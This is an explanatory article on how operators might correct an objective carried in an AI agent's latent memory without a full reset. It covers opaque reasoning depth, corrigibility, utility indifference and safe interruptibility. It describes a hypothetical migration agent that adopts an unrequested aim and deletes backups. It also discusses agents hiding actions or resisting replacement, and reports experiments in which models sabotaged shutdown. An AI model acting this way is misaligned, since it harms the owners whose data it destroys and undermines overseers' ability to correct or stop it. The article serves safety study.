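# Correcting an objective carried in an AI agent's latent state without a full reset

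## What does it mean for an agent to carry an objective in latent state?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model takes in text and produces more text, including commands for software tools. The program runs these commands, collects the results and calls the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one task. To keep the agent working towards the same objective, the program can store the objective as text that the model reads again at each step. The objective can also persist in arrays of numbers that the model computes internally and passes forward, in which case the agent carries it in latent state. A person who wants to change a written objective midway can edit the text, but an array of numbers has no separate entry for the objective, so the person may have to choose between wiping the whole array and altering numbers whose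 meaning nobody knows exactly.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program builds a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens in reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Codex sends the entire earlier exchange with every query, so the server does not need to store anything from the previous one.

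Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, put the loop into a formula:

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

At step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ by applying a rule, its policy π, to what it observes (oₜ), what it retrieves from memory (mₜ) and the task specification (Q), such as the user's instruction. After acting, the agent may store information such as a tool's output, a partial plan or a judgement of how the step went. It may also merge new entries with old ones or delete some. Then it observes again. Hu and colleagues treat Q as fixed for the length of a task, so an aim that the agent picks up halfway through is not part of Q and can influence later actions only through the observations or the memory.

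The agent's objective, or goal, is what it is currently trying to bring about, as shown by its actions over many steps. This definition is deliberately based on behaviour, because an agent may have a line in its notes file that begins with "Goal" and still act on something else. Such a line is evidence of an objective but doesn't define it. Progress is everything else worth keeping from a run, such as facts learned, work done and partial results.

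Suppose a company sets an agent to migrate its data from an old system to a new one, a 40-hour job that costs $100 an hour. At hour 12 the agent takes on the aim of cutting storage costs, which nobody asked for. At hour 30 the owner notices that the agent is deleting old backups. The owner wants the agent to aim instead to finish the migration and leave every backup alone, but to keep its record of which data it has already moved and checked. That record took 30 hours and $3,000 to produce. A full reset would clear the whole latent state and start again from the initial one. The moved data would still be in the new system, but if the agent's record existed only in its latent state, the agent would have to work out again what it had done. Correcting the objective changes what the agent does from hour 30 on, but no change to the agent's memory can restore the deleted backups.

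### Text memory and latent state

Suppose first that the agent keeps its aims in text memory, meaning notes, files or a transcript that a person can read and edit and that the model reads again at later steps. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, built agents of this kind. Their working memory is a short document with one part for goals and plans, one for salient facts and one for active inferences. The program puts it back into the prompt at every turn, and in one version the agent updates it by adding lines to a named section or deleting them. The owner of the migration agent could make the same sort of edit by hand, taking out "reduce storage costs" and leaving the list of migrated tables as it was. Hu and colleagues recommend text-like memory for exactly such uses, because people can inspect, audit and revise it entry by entry. (The aim may also turn up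 elsewhere in the transcript, so deleting one line may not be enough.)

The Hangman experiments also help explain why an objective needs a carrier. A model hosting the game picks a secret word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn, so the word is gone by the next guess. Baldelli and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for an agent that sees only the public conversation. If two words both fit the conversation, the agent has the same information whichever one it "chose", so it produces the same distribution of replies and cannot reliably give an answer that one word requires and the other forbids. The same reasoning applies to the migration agent. If an aim from hour 12 still governs what it does at hour 30, either a record of the aim or the material from which the agent forms it again each time must have lasted those eighteen hours.

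When that something is not text, it may be latent state, meaning vectors or matrices (lists or tables of numbers) that carry information from one step to a later one without being written as text. Hu and colleagues define latent memory in nearly the same way, as memory that the model's internal representations carry implicitly, and distinguish it from readable tokens and from memory in the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training fixes. They normally stay the same throughout a run, so they are unlikely to hold an aim that appeared at hour 12. Hu and colleagues count latent memory's low readability as an advantage because it protects private data, but it also makes the agent's objective hard for the owner to read at hour 30.

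### The kinds of latent carrier

Most language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token a vector, called its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The top layer outputs a vector called the hidden state, which the model uses to select the next token. Latent carriers differ in which of these internal numbers they keep and for how long.

A recurrent state has a fixed size, and the model updates it at every token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be a single vector of d numbers that summarises everything so far or, in models with linear attention, a d × d matrix. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) describes a small example, which adds one stored vector to each of a transformer's 62 layers. The vector holds the layer's output for the latest token, and the layer mixes it into its work on the next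 token at a learned strength of between 1.5 and 10 per cent. The whole state takes up 651 kilobytes, however long the text. It contains no entry for any earlier moment, so there would be no "hour 12" to look up. Something that happened a thousand tokens ago still has an effect only to the extent that each later token's computation passed along some transformed trace of it.

A KV cache grows with the text. For each token, each layer computes a key and a value, two vectors that let later tokens attend to it, and the cache stores them so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Commercial services keep these caches between calls. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its cache stores the keys and values but not the tokens. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* documentation says caches are typically cleared after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and always within an hour of last use, unless an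 extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page offers five minutes or one hour. If the migration agent paused over a weekend, its cache would be gone by Monday, and the service would recompute it from the text.

Learned memory vectors come from a component trained to condense text into a few vectors, which the model then processes alongside ordinary words. In *Memorilla* (2026), an encoder turns documents into a permanent store, and for each query a second module draws from it a fixed number of "soft memory tokens", vectors that fill word positions in the input. An agent with this memory played text adventures, adding every turn to its store. It completed 37.5 per cent of games that it had not seen in training in at least one of three attempts, against 25.0 per cent for the same agent with its full history in the prompt. The games lasted at most 50 turns,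 but the result shows latent memory helping an agent to act over a sequence of steps, which most work on latent carriers does not test. *The Latent Space* (2026), another survey, notes that such stores can persist when the context is cleared, so a full reset has to clear the store too.

Latent thoughts take the place of written reasoning. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its last hidden state directly back to itself as the next input. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that the vector goes in as though it were the embedding of a real word, although the model never selected a word. Hao and colleagues found signs that one such vector can hold several possible next steps at once. Zhu and colleagues compare about 15 bits for a written token with 40,960 bits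 for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, although the second figure is the maximum capacity, and a model may use much less. Other methods stay closer to language, such as SoftThinking, which feeds back a mixture of word embeddings weighted by probability (*Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, 2026). A log of those weights would at least show which words went into the mixture.

Hu and colleagues sort latent memory into three classes by origin. Generated memory consists of new vectors produced by a separate model or module, as in *Memorilla*. Reused memory, such as the KV cache or the recurrent state, carries earlier computation over directly. Coconut-style latent thoughts seem to fit here too, since the model passes on its own hidden state unchanged. Transformed memory is existing state that the system has pruned, merged or compressed, such as a KV cache stripped of the entries that later tokens attended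 to least. The class affects what someone can find by inspecting the memory. A raw KV cache keeps the model's activations in full, with separate entries for each token. Generation and compression can both lose information. Generated vectors can also drift over repeated rounds of reading and writing, and Hu and colleagues warn that compressed states are harder to interpret or verify than a cache carried over whole.

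### What a saved record can rebuild

The owner at hour 30 would find it more useful to know, for any of these carriers, whether the saved record contains everything that went into the carrier.

If an agent's model receives only text, the tokens and the model's parameters determine its KV cache, even though the cache may be gigabytes of unreadable numbers. An operator who has kept the tokens can discard the cache and run the model over the record again, which is called replay, to get the same cache apart from small numerical differences. The record can also be edited before replay, for example to remove the passages about storage costs. Caching services already do a small version of this. OpenAI's cache works only where the whole beginning of the prompt matches, so after an edit at hour 12, the model recomputes everything after that point from the edited text. A recurrent state can be rebuilt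 in the same way as long as only recorded tokens went into it, and so can many learned memory vectors. *FlashMem* (2026) writes the usual arrangement as a function, M = G(τ), where τ is the agent's history of observations and actions and M is the set of memory vectors, so anyone who has τ and G can compute M.

Latent thoughts break this arrangement. In Hao and colleagues' scheme, the vectors stay in the input sequence after the model returns to writing words, so the model continues to attend to them as it generates later words. A text log records only the words before and after the vectors. The Hangman host lost its secret because nobody kept the reasoning, whereas unwritten content in latent thoughts can keep influencing the agent for as long as it keeps the sequence.

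If the owner replays such a run with the same inputs, and the software behaves identically with no random choices, the model should repeat its original thoughts, including the old objective. If the owner changes the inputs to remove that objective, the model's later thoughts will change too. Suppose the agent had noticed at hour 20 that one customer table stores its dates in two formats, and had kept this only in latent form. An edited replay may or may not lead it to notice this again. Saving the vectors would let an operator restore the earlier state exactly, but would not show which part held the objective and which held the date formats. All this is deduced from the design. Hao and colleagues ran their analysis with GPT-2, a small early model, on self-contained logic puzzles, so their experiments don't show whether a latent thought would hold an objective over a run of many hours.

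Some systems fall in between. *NextMem* (2026) trains latent memory so that the system can turn it back into the original text, which a person can read even if the system itself uses the vectors. In Codex, when a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's server replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and, as Bolin puts it, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The user cannot read this item, but encryption alone does not make it latent state, because the decrypted content could be vectors or an ordinary summary in words. Bolin does not specify which.

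### Recurrent depth

Models with recurrent depth mostly do not carry an objective in latent state, although they appear to. They run the same block of layers several times before emitting a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) presents one with 3.5 billion parameters. For every token, the model starts from a fresh random vector, passes it through the block repeatedly, and then selects the token. Looping greatly improves its results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it solved 34.8 per cent with 32 loops and none with one.

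However, all of that happens within one token. Zhu and colleagues call this vertical recurrence, as opposed to horizontal recurrence, in which a state passes from token to token. When a recurrent-depth model moves on to the next token, it drops the looping vector, and later tokens access earlier ones through the KV cache, as in any other transformer. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) shows how little a model needs to keep from its loops. Its model discards each loop's keys and values as soon as it has updated the state, so its memory use does not rise with the number of loops. Recurrent depth therefore gives a model more unwritten computation per token, but adds no new channel between tokens that could carry an aim from hour 12 to hour 30.

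One exception is the warm start tested in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, in which the looping vector for a new token begins where the previous token's ended. This saves one or two loops on average and opens a channel between tokens. The channel is probably weak, because the same model follows similar paths from many different starting points, so much of what the starting vector contains should be lost over successive loops. Aviss deliberately builds a stronger combination. Her model can loop within a token, and it is a carrier because its stored vectors also pass from each token to the next.

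### Four tests of selective correction

Selective correction means replacing the objective while keeping the progress. Four tests decide whether an attempt has succeeded, and for the migration agent they come out like this:

1. The old objective is gone. The agent stops deleting backups, and it does not start saving on storage by some other route, such as thinning out archives.
2. The new objective is in force. The agent works to finish the migration and protects the backups even when a disk fills up and deletion would be the easy way out.
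3. Progress is intact. The agent can still tell which tables it has moved and checked, and it still handles the two date formats correctly.
4. The change lasts. The agent behaves at hour 40 as it did just after the correction.

An attempt can pass some of these tests and fail others. A full reset passes the first and very likely passes the second once the owner has given the new instruction, but it fails the third for anything that existed only in the latent state. If the owner adds an instruction without removing anything, the agent may carry out the migration and keep its record but also continue trimming storage, because it can do both. The absence of the old objective therefore needs its own test. An overly broad edit to the numbers in the latent state might remove both the old objective and the record of which tables have been moved, and the owner would find out when the agent began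 moving the same tables again.

The fourth test checks for relapse, and it is the only one that requires waiting. A relapse is a return to the old objective some steps after a correction seemed to work. The migration agent could relapse in at least two ways. Part of the old objective may have survived in its latent state and may regain influence as the run continues. Or the correction may have removed the objective completely, but the agent may form it again because whatever prompted it at hour 12 is still present.

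## Do agents in use today carry objectives this way?

Every agent that runs on a transformer has some latent state, because the model attends to earlier tokens through a KV cache, but the agent's objective does not necessarily depend on that state. In the usual design, the user's instruction also stays in the prompt as text, so an operator can discard the cache and recompute it. To show that an objective is carried in latent state, an experimenter would have to remove the objective from everything the model reads, leave the latent state unchanged, and find that the agent still pursued the objective over many steps. Most of the evidence about current systems shows only that a latent state exists or that it improves performance.

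### Open models with recurrent layers

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contains Gated DeltaNet layers, a form of linear attention in which each layer keeps a recurrent state. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 combines recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. An agent built on either model carries some information forward in a recurrent state, through which input from hour 12 can affect its behavior at hour 30.

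But an agent program can give such a model the same prompt as any other, with the instruction and the transcript written out. If the prompt includes an instruction to finish the migration, the model can read and follow it regardless of what its recurrent state contains. The architecture allows the state to carry an objective but doesn't require it to.

The state also stays closely tied to the text. In a September 2026 post, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains that DeltaNet layers usually process tokens one at a time, but an equivalent calculation can produce each token directly from the earlier ones, largely in parallel. The same is true of Mamba, another recurrent design. The owner of a migration agent built on such a model could therefore replay an edited transcript without processing 30 hours of text token by token.

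### What Memorilla's vectors held

Some research systems give an agent latent memory on purpose. With *Memorilla*, an agent's success in text adventures rose from 10 to 15 of 40 games (25.0 to 37.5 per cent), counting the best of three attempts. Ten of the 40 games were repeats. Averaged over all attempts, success rose from 18.6 to 24.2 per cent. An untrained memory module, which put eight uninformative vectors in front of the prompt, lowered success to 15.3 per cent, so the gain came from what the trained module had learned to extract.

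However, the agent with latent memory also had the full history in its prompt, including the opening message that states the game's objective. The trained module recomputes its eight memory vectors from the store before each action, so only the store persists.

In the shorter games, the objective may never have entered the store. The system cuts each observation to 200 characters before storing it, and in the published example, the first 200 characters of the game are all decorative title banner. In the longer games, the system stores whole observations in blocks of five turns but keeps only the last four blocks, so the opening message drops out after about 25 turns.

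The memory did improve the agent's use of its progress. The agent wandered less between rooms it had already explored, and it was better at sequences such as unlocking a container and then opening it. If the migration agent had a memory like this, the owner could still change its written objective by editing the prompt. The games did not test whether a memory full of turns spent deleting backups would lead the agent to resume deleting them, because the games' objectives did not change partway through.

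### Hidden vectors alongside written tokens

An ordinary transformer ends each pass by choosing a token, and only that token's embedding goes into the next pass. Wang and colleagues introduced the full-bandwidth transformer in August 2026. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, it uses a learned gate to combine the new token's embedding with the final hidden state of the pass that produced the token, and the result becomes the next input. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a later version of the Redwood post, point out that this chain of opaque state can run through a whole context window. The model still writes a token at each step, unlike Coconut during its latent thoughts, so its transcript looks like any other model's.

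Wang and colleagues got a base model with one billion parameters to write shorter reasoning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with equal or better accuracy. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. These results concern the length of reasoning on single problems and do not show an objective persisting in the hidden channel.

With this design, an operator who keeps every token should still be able to replay a run, since each hidden vector depends only on the tokens and the parameters. The replay would have to go token by token, because each step uses the final vector from the previous one. The tokens would be enough to rebuild the state, but a person reading them might learn less about what the agent was aiming at.

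Two other research designs would complicate a correction. Abstract chain of thought adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary without tying them to human language. An operator could log and replay these tokens exactly but could not search them for an aim of cutting storage costs. Test-time training updates the model's parameters during a run, by the same procedure used to train it originally. The parameters then carry information from step to step, so a full reset would have to restore the original parameters as well as clear the state. Redwood Research counts test-time training as a way of storing opaque state, though a generally less worrying one than Coconut.

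### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much computation a system can do without writing anything down. The paper treats the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and marks certain points as interpretable, such as the tokens the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through an interpretable point. If several circuits of reasonable size compute the same function, the measure uses the shallowest one.

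Operations that can happen at the same time add nothing to the length of a path. To add four numbers, a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums, which takes two steps. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, so making a model wider increases its depth only slowly. For a transformer that reasons in writing, the longest opaque path is a single pass through the layers, and Sheffield and colleagues approximate its length as

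depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden vector, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Sheffield and colleagues put every open model that reasons in writing at 17,000 or less.

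Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how depth grows when other things pass forward unwritten. In the same letters, and leaving out constant factors, their results are:

| What passes forward unwritten | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Only the KV cache of an ordinary transformer | L × (log S + log d) |
| The state of a recurrent network | (L + S) × log d |
| Latent thoughts, over N steps | N × L × (log S + log d) |
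| Black-box memory that the model reads and rewrites between queries | no limit in terms of L, S and d |

The second row is a general bound for recurrent networks. Mamba and DeltaNet have less depth than this because the parallel calculation does not add depth with each token. Redwood Research calls their increase in depth moderate, but Sheffield and colleagues find the extra depth of Kimi K3 "somewhat concerning".

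An opaque path ends wherever the model writes readable text, so text summaries do not lengthen it. If the migration agent calls the 60-layer model 500 times and writes a summary after each call, its opaque serial depth is still 5,100. If each call instead reads a stored vector and stores an updated one for the next, an opaque path can run through all 500 calls, with a length of about 2.5 million.

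For the owner at hour 30, though, depth is only indirect evidence. One vector that the agent stored at hour 12 and read at hour 30 would add a single link to the chain, but it might hold the entire objective. Low depth also does not guarantee legible notes. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's tokens as interpretable if the model first learned them from human-readable material and its developers have not repurposed them as some other kind of data. The tokens still count even if later training makes the writing garbled, because Sheffield and colleagues want a measure that a developer can work out before training starts.

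Redwood Research wrote in September 2026 that some AI models form text-based memories and that models might use stored activations in the future. The group follows the question closely, but outsiders cannot inspect the memory of closed commercial systems, so some of these systems could already use stored activations.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. The report alarmed many safety researchers, who rely on a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI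 safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, which dates from 2023, could do little in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write out most of a long chain of reasoning. Pachocki did not say whether Astra loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well.

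Greenblatt's objection was that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could easily raise it. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the same week, guesses at three or four loops. Even within Pachocki's limit, the change could be noticeable. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's earlier models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews.)

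Most of this argument is irrelevant to an objective carried from hour to hour, because looping adds computation within a token but no new channel between tokens. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs each token through the same 22 layers twice. The second round produces its own keys and values, so the KV cache is as large as a conventional 44-layer model's. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, with the loops taking place before each token, contrary to Kahn's claim that the final answer is its only output in natural language.

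If Astra works like this, an aim from hour 12 would reach hour 30 through the transcript and the KV cache, and the owner could edit the transcript and recompute the cache. Extra depth could still make correction harder indirectly. A model that can do more computation within a token might work out the aim of cutting storage costs afresh at each step, from bills and disk warnings in the transcript, and never write it down. The owner would then have no line to delete, and clearing the latent state would not help, because the agent's hidden reasoning would produce the aim again from the same material.

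### Encrypted compaction

OpenAI's server puts an encrypted item into Codex's shortened conversations. People could easily mistake the encryption for a sign of latent state, but the item could be text or vectors. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1, its first reasoning model, as Raschka points out, and that reasoning is ordinary text.

Whether the item is text or vectors would matter most to OpenAI. If it is text, someone with the key could in principle find "reduce storage costs" and remove it, and the compaction would add nothing to opaque serial depth. If it is vectors, decryption would give OpenAI numbers that are as hard to correct selectively as any other latent state, and repeated compactions could form a chain of opaque memories.

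The user cannot edit the encrypted item in either case, but may be able to do without it. Until the first compaction, the user's side has the entire exchange as text and can save it. A user who saved it could later discard the item and start a new conversation from an edited copy of the text and the visible record of what the agent did after the compaction. Codex compacted the conversation because it was too long, so the user would probably have to shorten it too, and would lose any progress that the new version left out.

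## What do stopping and correcting an agent require of its memory?

To correct an agent, an operator needs it not to resist and needs a way to change the objective it acts on. Theorists have mostly studied resistance, and they generally assume that programmers wrote the objective and know where to find it. But the migration agent's owner never wrote the aim of cutting storage costs, and cannot look it up if the agent carries it in latent state.

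### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the term "corrigible" for an agent that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". Such an agent meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
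4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, so the new agents have to be corrigible too.

Most agents would not meet these conditions by default. Suppose an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score on a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. If the programmers replace U, the agent will stop maximising it, which usually leads to a lower score on U. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the replacement, even if it knows that the programmers never intended U. By this argument, a migration agent that maximised storage savings would have a reason to hide its deletions from the owner.

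Soares and colleagues worked through the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. It has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S. Suppose it expects to score 10 if it carries on and 4 if it shuts down. It then gains 6 by keeping the programmers away from the button. If the score for shutting down were 15 instead, it would gain 5 by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A correction term f makes the two cases equal:

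U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action and E is an expected value. In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed and has no incentive to influence it. Stuart Armstrong devised this approach, which is called utility indifference.

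Making an agent indifferent to shutdown has two serious faults. First, the agent will make no effort to keep its shutdown working. If it writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines, it will leave out the stop function to save the slightest effort, because the correction term f makes up for whatever it loses under the shutdown utility U_S. Second, the agent can raise its expected score by arranging when the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it calculates its expected score only from the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and those are now all heads.

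Soares and colleagues left the problem open, and later researchers have mostly narrowed or restated it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, in which the agent should shut down when someone presses the button and should not try to prevent or cause the press. It drops the rule against causing the press, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage someone to press the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates.

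Another approach is to keep the agent uncertain about its objective, so that it treats a human's intervention as information about what the human wants. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this works if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and it models the human as reasonably rational, and works less well as either condition weakens. Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty as a general solution. In their example, an agent told to maximise human satisfaction would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises the related objection that the agent must already be trying to serve the human's utility function, which nobody knows how to ensure.

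Training might produce corrigible agents without any of this. *The Veto Variable* cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference could make corrigibility self-reinforcing, but finds no result that settles whether training produces agents like that or agents that guard their goals.

### Interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines what an agent learns when people keep interrupting it. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving travel time aside, this lowers the average value of going outside from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, and the people who only wanted to keep it dry have changed its task.

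An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

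Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

The reward just received is r, the next state is s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action that follows. If an operator forces the robot to stand still, Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, counts standing still towards the value of the previous step.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 0.9 per step. Moving to the second gives 1, and so does the normal action there. However, an operator interrupts the agent in the second state at least half the time, and an interrupted step gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With them, it is worth at most 1.75, while staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account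 therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

Sarsa learns to do this, whereas Q-learning still assigns the move a value of 2. A small change makes Sarsa safe. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs hold only in the long run, for finite environments in which the agent keeps trying every action, and they require the probability of interruption to approach certainty gradually. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent in any deterministic computable environment. They are unsure about policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses such methods.

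The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility. The result concerns what an agent learns from interruptions and doesn't address what remains in its memory afterwards. In Sarsa, interruptions distort the learned table of values. The closest equivalent in a language model is its parameters, which normally stay fixed during a run. A pause at hour 30 might still influence the migration agent through a record in its transcript, but the theorems don't cover that.

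Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the task is right. They want the robot to go back to carrying boxes as if nothing had happened. But the migration agent has the wrong task, so a safely interruptible version would go back to deleting backups as soon as the pause ended.

### Willingness and means

An agent can be willing to accept correction even when its operator has no means of correcting it. A perfectly corrigible migration agent would hide nothing and resist nothing, but its owner might still not know which numbers in its latent state to change. In 2015, Soares and colleagues considered the AI systems of the day correctable because anyone who found a bug could "simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". The owner of an agent with latent state can still set every number to any value, but that helps only if the owner knows which values to choose.

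Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that an operator can stop an unwilling agent by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes, because the model's commands take effect only through the surrounding program. Perez also reviews experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in some cases despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown. The scenarios were artificial and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are reason enough to put the stop mechanism where the agent can't reach it.

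An agent's willingness to be corrected can partly make up for its owner's lack of means to correct it. If the migration agent reliably defers to its owner, a new instruction to leave the backups alone might be enough, even with traces of the old aim still in its latent state. Corrigibility may also limit how an agent stores its aims. An agent that moved its aims from readable notes into vectors would make itself harder to correct, even if it never resisted correction, and so would arguably breach the fourth condition. But if its designers chose the latent memory, the agent's corrigibility would not restore the means of correction that readable notes gave the owner.

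### Five abilities

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly than Orseau and Armstrong, to cover an operator's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent. For correcting an objective, a slightly different division is more useful: the operator may be able to halt the agent, inspect its objective, selectively replace it, confirm the change, and roll back to an earlier state.

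Halting works through the program, so it does not depend on what carries the objective. But halting alone does not change the objective, so if the program saves the latent state and reloads it later, the agent continues with the same objective. When Soares and colleagues discuss what shutting down should mean, their easiest case is an agent that suspends itself to disk and turns off the power, which would leave all its aims intact.

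*Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (2026) describes a game character that claimed to have picked up some scattered notebook pages, although its memory recorded that someone else had. Resuming from the same saved memory of 11,301 tokens reproduced the mistake, but resuming with a differently framed task produced the right answer, so the memory did not need rebuilding. This is a single case and concerns a fact rather than an objective, so it is only weak evidence that a new instruction could redirect an agent whose memory still held an old objective.

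The law has focused on stopping AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires that an overseer of a high-risk system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies what an operator must preserve or when the system may restart. If a rule required the migration agent's owner to preserve and reload its whole latent state, the agent would restart with the objective that needed correcting.

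How well an owner can inspect an agent's memory depends heavily on how it is stored, since the owner can read a notes file but not a vector. Even text is not conclusive evidence of what drives the agent. Bengio and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its actions.

Selective replacement depends most on how the memory is stored, because only text has a separate line to delete. *StateWise* (2026) shows why preserving the rest of the memory matters. It tested agents on 150 cases, changing one memory record at a time. Corrupting the record made agents fail more tasks and take more unsafe actions. Removing the record reduced the harm but left agents without information they needed to finish.

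After a correction, the owner can watch what the agent does to check that the correction worked, whether the objective was stored as text or in latent state. The owner can also reread the memory to see that the line is gone, but only if the memory is text.

Rolling back requires a saved copy, which a program can restore exactly whether it holds vectors or text. Restoring a snapshot of the latent state from hour 11 would remove the aim that appeared at hour 12, but also 19 hours of progress, whereas the owner of a text memory could restore just one passage. Neither would bring back the deleted backups, because that requires the agent's actions to be reversible. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals for "undo stacks", which group actions into chunks that an operator can reverse together.

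### What a correction costs

The cost of correcting an agent affects whether anyone does it. Suppose a full reset costs the $3,000 spent producing the migration agent's record, and a selective edit costs $50. The owner fears that if the agent keeps its present objective, it will delete something that would cost $20,000 to replace.

A correction that is sure to work is worth making when the chance of harm multiplied by $20,000 exceeds the cost of the correction. The chance must be above 3,000 / 20,000 = 15 per cent to justify the reset, and above 50 / 20,000 = 0.25 per cent to justify the edit. An owner who put the chance of harm at 10 per cent would expect to lose $2,000 by leaving the agent uncorrected. That is less than the $3,000 cost of a reset but far more than the $50 cost of an edit, so the owner would do better to correct the agent only if an edit were possible.

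Edits to latent state may fail, however. Let p be the chance of harm and q the chance that the edit works, and suppose that a failed edit leaves p unchanged. The expected cost of editing is then

50 + (1 − q) × p × 20,000

and the expected cost of resetting is still $3,000, assuming that a reset always works. If p is 50 per cent, the edit is cheaper only when it works more than about 70 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, the edit needs to work only about 26 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent it needs about 84. So the more dangerous the agent, the more reliable an edit has to be before it beats a reset.

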